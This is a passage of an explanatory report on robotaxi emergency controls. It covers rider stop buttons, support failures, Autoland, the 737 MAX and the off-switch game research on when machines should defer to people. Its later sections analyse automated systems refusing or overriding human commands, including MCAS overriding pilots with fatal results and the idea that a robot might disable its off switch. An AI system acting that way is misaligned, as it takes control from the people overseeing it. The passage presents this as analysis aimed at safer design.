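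China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the suspected cause. It would require the car to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. The rule would be useful even if the Wuhan outage had a different cause, because if a fleet needs its network to stop safely, every car can lose that ability at once.

### What riders can press

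The table compares the help each service offers. The Waymo entries come from its help pages, including *In-car features*, and the Zoox entries come from its *Rider Manual* (2025). The Tesla entries come from the Cybercab guide and *Get Support With Robotaxi*, and the Apollo Go entries come from Smith's rides and the Wuhan reports.

| Service | Ending a ride early | Reaching a person | Advice after an unexpected stop |
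|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | Support button, or 911 through the app | Stay belted in |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen, which support staff then confirm | Screen, app, phone or overhead emergency button | Stay belted in unless told to leave |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or an overhead STOP button | Support button or phone | Stay inside unless told otherwise |
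| Apollo Go | No early stop that Smith could find, but riders could change the destination | SOS or general support | Stay belted in |

A request to pull over is the safest of these controls when nothing urgent is happening, because the car looks for a suitable place to stop. But it can be slow, and Smith's Waymo sometimes drove on for several minutes and several blocks. Zoox's procedure also involves talking to support staff, so a bad connection could delay the stop further.

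Tesla's STOP button has a misleading label. Pressing it signals the car to pull over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support, but the car may keep going for some time, especially on a highway. A rider who expects the car to brake immediately may think the button is broken.

Sometimes a rider needs the car to stop within seconds, for instance if it is heading for a flooded underpass. In the Cybercab, pulling the door lever all the way up releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, though at high speed it may pull over instead. Tesla warns that misusing these controls can cause a crash. According to Not a Tesla App, when Tesla first opened its robotaxi service, passengers had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons, but only the employee in the front seat had a "Stop in Lane" button.

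Another problem is that the lever does different things depending on how hard a rider pulls it. A gentle pull opens the door normally when the car has stopped but does nothing during the ride, while a full pull triggers the emergency release. A rider who is panicking or has never used the lever before is likely to pull hard.

Calling support works if somebody answers and can help. Smith waited several seconds for an agent at both Waymo and Apollo Go. The Waymo agent could tell the car to pull over but couldn't close its windows. InsideEVs describes a Tesla robotaxi that kept circling a parking lot while the employee on board did nothing. The rider called support after the sixth loop, and the car made another loop before a second agent stopped it.

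The help line can also fail along with the car if both use the same data link, as may have happened in Wuhan. The rider's own phone is a useful backup because it has a separate connection, and Waymo's *Contact Support* advises riders to keep it handy. Zoox riders may also misunderstand whom they are calling, since the overhead emergency button reaches Zoox's staff, not 911.

### Staying in the car or getting out

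Passengers can open the door without a network connection or an agent's help, and Zoox and Tesla both fit mechanical releases. In Zoox's robotaxi, the rider pulls a handle in the window well while pushing the door. In a Tesla Cybercab without power, the door may be heavy and the window may shatter. In Wuhan, the doors worked, but traffic outside kept passengers in their seats.

After a collision, Waymo tells riders to stay belted unless they urgently need to get out, while Tesla tells them to leave and move to a safe area if they can do so safely. Either could be right, depending on the road. A belted passenger has some protection if another car hits the stopped vehicle, unlike someone on foot, but a passenger who reaches the sidewalk is away from traffic.

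Suppose, using invented numbers, that sitting in a car stopped in a fast lane carries 100 units of risk a minute, as in the earlier comparison of stopping places, and that walking to safety carries a one-time risk of 2,000 units. Staying is safer if help will come within 20 minutes. Otherwise, leaving is safer. A rider who is told that staff are 5 minutes away compares 500 units with 2,000 and stays. If help doesn't come and the rider is repeatedly told to expect it in another 5 minutes, staying will seem safer each time, and the rider could sit there for two hours at a total risk of 12,000 units.

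If the operator doesn't know when help can reach a stranded rider, saying so would be more useful than giving a hopeful estimate. On an elevated road with nowhere to walk, leaving the vehicle would still be unsafe. The rider would need police to hold back the traffic, and the sooner someone calls them, the better.

### What information calms or misleads a rider

Wrong information can be more dangerous than none. In April 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit, joined a highway and then slowed to look for a place to pull over while other traffic was travelling at 80 to 90 mph. A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped within seconds. At another point the screen stuck on the message "Please exit safely" while the car was moving at 40 mph (Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026)). The passenger knew not to obey the message, but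 a child or someone who had just woken up might have tried to get out.

Experiments suggest that the content of a message matters as much as its presence. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked by itself. Drivers preferred to hear the reason ("Obstacle ahead") and drove better with it than with a message that only described the action ("The car is braking"). Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so the most calming message may not be the most useful. However, these participants were driving, and a passenger has less use for the information.

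In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) studied passengers by showing 232 people simulated automated drives with explanations that were sometimes wrong. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and made them want control more. People also rated the car's driving as worse when the explanations were wrong, though it was identical.

That may be a sensible reaction, since a car that misdescribes the road may also have misperceived it. But a faulty display could prompt riders to stop a car that is driving well, and a convincing one could keep them from stopping a car that is driving badly. The study collected ratings, so it can't show when a rider would press a stop button. Fleet records could show this if companies published how often riders stop their cars and what the cars were doing at the time.

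### Riders who don't respond

Sometimes the car works but the passenger doesn't respond. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after the ride had ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911, according to *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026).

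Austin's emergency services recorded 99 "sleepers", passengers who fell asleep in a robotaxi and prompted a 911 call, in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Austin officials say San Francisco had 250 in 2025 (TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*). A taxi driver could shake the passenger awake, but a remote assistant has only a camera and a speaker. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

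Only about three of Austin's 99 calls, or 3 percent, ended with a trip to the hospital. A needless call can do harm, because an ambulance crew tied up with a sleeping passenger may be late for someone else. Calling 911 can still be the right decision. At that rate, it does less expected harm than waiting if leaving an ill passenger without help is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless call.

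Better ways of waking people would reduce calls without leaving ill passengers alone for longer. A car could vibrate the seat or turn up the lights, and a sensor that detects breathing would help the assistant tell whether a passenger is asleep or having an emergency. The company could also send its own staff, but only if they can arrive about as fast as an ambulance. Cities' emergency crews now do much of this work. In a Bloomberg article reprinted by TTNews, Smith said that companies have less incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility.

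### When stopping is the wrong response

A passenger who is having a medical emergency may need the car to keep moving. In December 2025 a woman on her way to a hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and then 911. If the car had pulled over at the first sign of trouble, she might have been left waiting for an ambulance farther from the hospital. If a passenger has stopped breathing, it may be better to stop where an ambulance crew can reach the car quickly. The car can't easily tell these emergencies apart, so a person has to find out what is happening and decide whether the car should stop.

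Rescuers may also need to open the vehicle from outside. On a Zoox robotaxi, they break the glass to reach a release handle to the right of the doors, according to Zoox (2025). The procedure differs for other robotaxis. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told Bloomberg that firefighters can't look up each company's procedure during a four-minute response, and he asked for one standard approach.

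Stopping can be worse still when the danger is outside the car. If someone is following or threatening a passenger, a button that pulls the car over would help the attacker. A robotaxi will not drive at a person standing in front of it, so anyone can hold it in place by standing there. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo advising riders to call 911 through the app, speak to support or change the destination.

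Changing the destination is the most useful of these options while the road is clear, since the car could head for a police station or a busy street. But Waymo says on a help page about personal security that the car may stay where it is until police arrive. Staying put makes sense if moving could injure someone, but the passenger then depends on locked doors, closed windows and how soon the police come.

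### Autoland: one button for the whole emergency

Small aircraft have a control that requires even less of a passenger. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, can land a plane when the pilot can no longer fly. After a passenger presses one button, the system picks an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, and flies there. It sends automated radio messages to tell air traffic control what is happening, and shows the passengers where they are going and how long it will take. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

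An aircraft passenger using Garmin's system decides only that the pilot needs replacing, which is usually obvious. A robotaxi passenger who presses a stop button is judging the automation, with much less evidence. Garmin also had to automate the rest of the journey to a safe place, because an aircraft can't stop in midair. A robotaxi can stop almost anywhere, which makes it tempting to leave the rest of the problem to the rider and a call center.

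Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast radio messages saying that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. But according to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were able to fly. They had put on oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure, and they chose to leave Autoland engaged after it switched itself on as designed.

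The landing is good evidence that the automation can finish a flight. But no passengers were on board and nobody pressed the button, so the landing didn't test whether a frightened passenger would find the button and press it in time. The false radio message was harmless here because it made controllers clear the way. The system sent it after inferring the pilots' condition from the loss of cabin pressure and their lack of input, much as a robotaxi's remote assistant has to infer a silent rider's condition from a camera.

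## When should a machine delay or refuse a human command?

Autoland's mistake about its pilots did no harm, but a similar mistake is far more dangerous when it causes a machine to ignore people who are trying to take control. A machine that obeys every input is also dangerous, because a knee can turn a steering wheel, a remote assistant can answer a question about a scene that has since changed, and a toddler can press a stop button. Any rule that blocks such commands will sometimes block a correct one.

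### Filtering out accidents

The simplest filter ignores inputs that are too weak or too brief to be deliberate. Suppose a car ignores any turn of the wheel that lasts less than 0.3 seconds. That would filter out a bump from a knee, but a driver swerving around debris at 110 km/h would travel another 9 m before the car responded.

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems, requires a filter of this kind but lets the manufacturer set the numbers. According to the copy of the text on MarkLines, an automotive information site, steering overrides the system when it exceeds a set force and duration, and this threshold must vary with signs that the driver is attentive. The off switch must have its own protection, such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The car must also ensure that the driver is steering when the system switches off.

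If the driver brakes harder than the car is braking, the car obeys. But if the driver isn't holding the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The car may also obey the accelerator, but only as far as it can still meet the regulation's other requirements, such as keeping a sufficient following distance.

The regulation also allows the car to weaken or suppress a driver's input, from any control, if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency maneuver, the car may delay switching off until the danger has passed. The regulation does not require either response, and both depend on the car assessing the danger correctly.

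### Stale commands and bad advice

A remote command can become wrong by the time it reaches the vehicle. To detect this, the vehicle stamps each video image with the time the camera took it, and each command returns the time stamp of the last image the operator saw. The vehicle discards the command if that image is too old by its own clock. With a limit of half a second, a car at 30 km/h moves at most 4.2 m between taking the image and accepting the command. Numbering the commands also prevents a delayed one from replacing a newer one.

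The age limit should not normally apply to stop commands, because a late "stop" usually causes only a needless stop, while a late "go" can cause a crash. A needless stop can still be serious on a railroad crossing.

A half-second time limit is too short for remote assistance because the assistant may need several seconds to think. Instead, the vehicle has to check whether anything the answer depended on has changed. All seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry said their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate." Markey's office doubts these assurances because of the school bus incident in Austin. A time stamp would not have helped in that case because the agent's answer was wrong from the start.

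The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, give the machine a narrower power, limited to braking. A person may drive such a vehicle manually, at up to 6 km/h, for maintenance or after a minimal risk maneuver. The person may also do this from outside by remote control, within 10 m and in direct sight of the vehicle. Unless it has failed, the automated system must keep detecting obstacles and help the driver stop before hitting one. A false detection would therefore cause little more than a needless stop at walking pace.

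### The 737 MAX

Boeing let software on the 737 MAX push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor on the left side of its nose. The sensor measured the angle at which the wings met the air, and it read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a working sensor on the other side, but the software, called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), used only one sensor per flight. It responded to the false reading by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down, for up to about 10 seconds at a time.

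The captain brought the nose back up with switches on the control column. This interrupted MCAS, but it could start again 5 seconds after he released the switches, and he had to counter it more than 20 times. Indonesia's accident investigators found that he then handed control to the first officer without explaining the corrections he had been making. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

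On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that cutoff for MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim system, so a pilot's most natural response no longer worked. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two switches could disconnect the tail's electric motor, and one crew had used them to save a Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed with a different crew in October 2018. The pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used them too on March 10, 2019, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. The motor was later reconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

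MCAS opposed the pilots' commands without evaluating them. It wasn't designed to adjust to repeated corrections, so it responded to the twentieth the same way as the first. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the sensors show a high angle of attack, and its input is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

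An aircraft may sometimes be right to refuse a pilot's command. An Airbus A330 normally prevents a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. Air France 447 lost that protection when its airspeed data failed. Removing the protection was reasonable because it relied on that data, but it meant the confused pilots could stall the aircraft.

### The off-switch game

Computer scientists have tried to work out in general when a machine should defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to benefit a person but unsure what benefits them. The robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

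Suppose a car plans to drive around a stopped truck. It estimates an 80 percent chance that this is a good idea, worth 10 points, and a 20 percent chance that it is a bad one, worth −20. Stopping is worth zero. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the car defers to a person who judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, the average is:

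0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

| How often the person errs | Go ahead | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 10% of the time | 4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| One time in three | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% of the time | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

A car does best to defer to a reliable person, who blocks its bad plans and allows its good ones. If the person errs more than a third of the time, the car does better not to defer.

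The threshold depends heavily on the car's confidence. If the car is 98 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.4 points and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 4 percent of the time. If it is completely certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. A robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and it gains whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. They then considered a person who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is:

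σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

*S* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the plan rises with its true value, and *C* is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's good judgment. The paper's example of a person who should not have the final say is an unaccompanied toddler in a self-driving car. Offering the toddler "a big red off switch" would be irresponsible. Making a robot as uncertain as possible is not a solution, because it then can't tell which plans are worth proposing.

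Under this model, MCAS was also wrong to treat the captain's corrections as uninformative. Suppose that one activation in 1,000 is false, and that pilots counter 90 percent of false activations but only 10 percent of needed ones. Each correction then multiplies the odds that the activation is false by nine, and after four corrections the probability is about 87 percent. This assumes that each correction is an independent judgment, but a confused pilot may repeat the same mistake, as the Air France co-pilot did when he kept raising the nose.

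Later papers loosened the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error, arguing that the original patterns are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell's team acknowledged a gap in their own work, which is that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the robot's access to other sources as a third condition on deference, alongside the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

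### What if the machine misjudges the person?

All of this depends on the machine's estimates, which may be wrong. If the car in the example is 98 percent sure when it should be 80 percent sure, it will overrule a person who errs 10 percent of the time. It calculates that overruling will earn 9.4 points on average, but the actual average is 4, compared with 6.8 for deferring.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person values. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than one that always obeys, and its long-run advantage is larger when the person errs more. They write that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

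The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of what people care about is incomplete. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. For instance, a car whose model covers speed and safety but not nausea might treat a sick passenger's request to slow down as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed robots that always obeyed, so it is safer to include too much in the model than too little.

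Milli and colleagues also suggest that a robot can use its own disagreement as a warning that its model is bad. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders while calculating whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, a bad model was the more likely explanation, so it kept obeying. This improved results when features were missing from the model. But a robotaxi may receive only one order per trip from a passenger, so it would have to learn from other passengers, who may be quite different. For now, Milli and colleagues advise that robots err on the side of obedience.

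Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set conditions for both the person and the machine, without assuming that the person is rational. The machine must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down whenever the person tells it to, and cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the person worse off on average than a neutral outcome. The person must be vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the machine continue would be worse, given what they know. If all three conditions hold, the machine does no harm on average. This holds even if the person asks for far too many shutdowns, as long as they never miss a necessary one.

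Such vigilance is a lot to ask of a driver. The drivers who hit an object in Volvo's test-track experiments were looking at it, but they were not vigilant in this sense. Carey and Everitt make the machine responsible for keeping the person vigilant, for example by explaining the consequences of its plans. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by what the person really values, which the machine has only partial information about. With full information, it would have much less need for instructions.

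Of their conditions, caution is the most useful for vehicles because it makes a safe way of stopping part of the design. They note that switching a system off immediately can be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network. By contrast, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the machine's task. This model suits a robot arm, which is usually safest when it stops moving, better than a car in traffic.

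### A stop button in a tunnel

A robotaxi is travelling at 80 km/h through a road tunnel when a passenger presses stop. The nearest emergency lay-by is 600 m ahead. Braking at 3 m/s², the car could stop in its lane in about 7 seconds, over 82 m, or stop in the lay-by in about 31 seconds. If it drives on for 5 seconds while it asks the passenger to confirm, it travels 111 m before acting on the command.

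| Reason for pressing | Obey at once | Obey at the lay-by | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child leaned on the button | Blocks the lane for nothing | Brief, needless stop | An adult can cancel |
| The passenger feels sick | Leaves them in a live lane | Stops within 31 seconds | Delays help slightly |
| There is smoke in the cabin | Strands them in the lane | Gets them out of traffic | Wastes 5 seconds |
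| The car hasn't detected a stopped truck ahead | May prevent the crash | Comes too late | Probably comes too late |

When a passenger presses the stop button in a tunnel, the best single policy is for the car to stop at the next lay-by, because stopping in a lane exposes the passenger to traffic and most reasons for pressing the button can wait half a minute. This policy fails when the passenger has noticed something the car has missed, which is also when there is the least reason to rely on the car's judgment.

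The car can combine the policies by slowing down and heading for the lay-by immediately, asking the passenger for the reason on the way, and stopping in its lane if the passenger presses again or uses a separate emergency control. A second press is also evidence that the first was deliberate, although a child may press twice.

The UN's new rules leave manufacturers much of the choice about when a vehicle should delay or refuse a command. Holzer, in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, reports that passengers in driverless vehicles without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop. If the car waits for the passenger to confirm that request, it can fail to stop because the passenger has fainted or the voice link has failed. The car should therefore still pull into a lay-by if it receives no confirmation.
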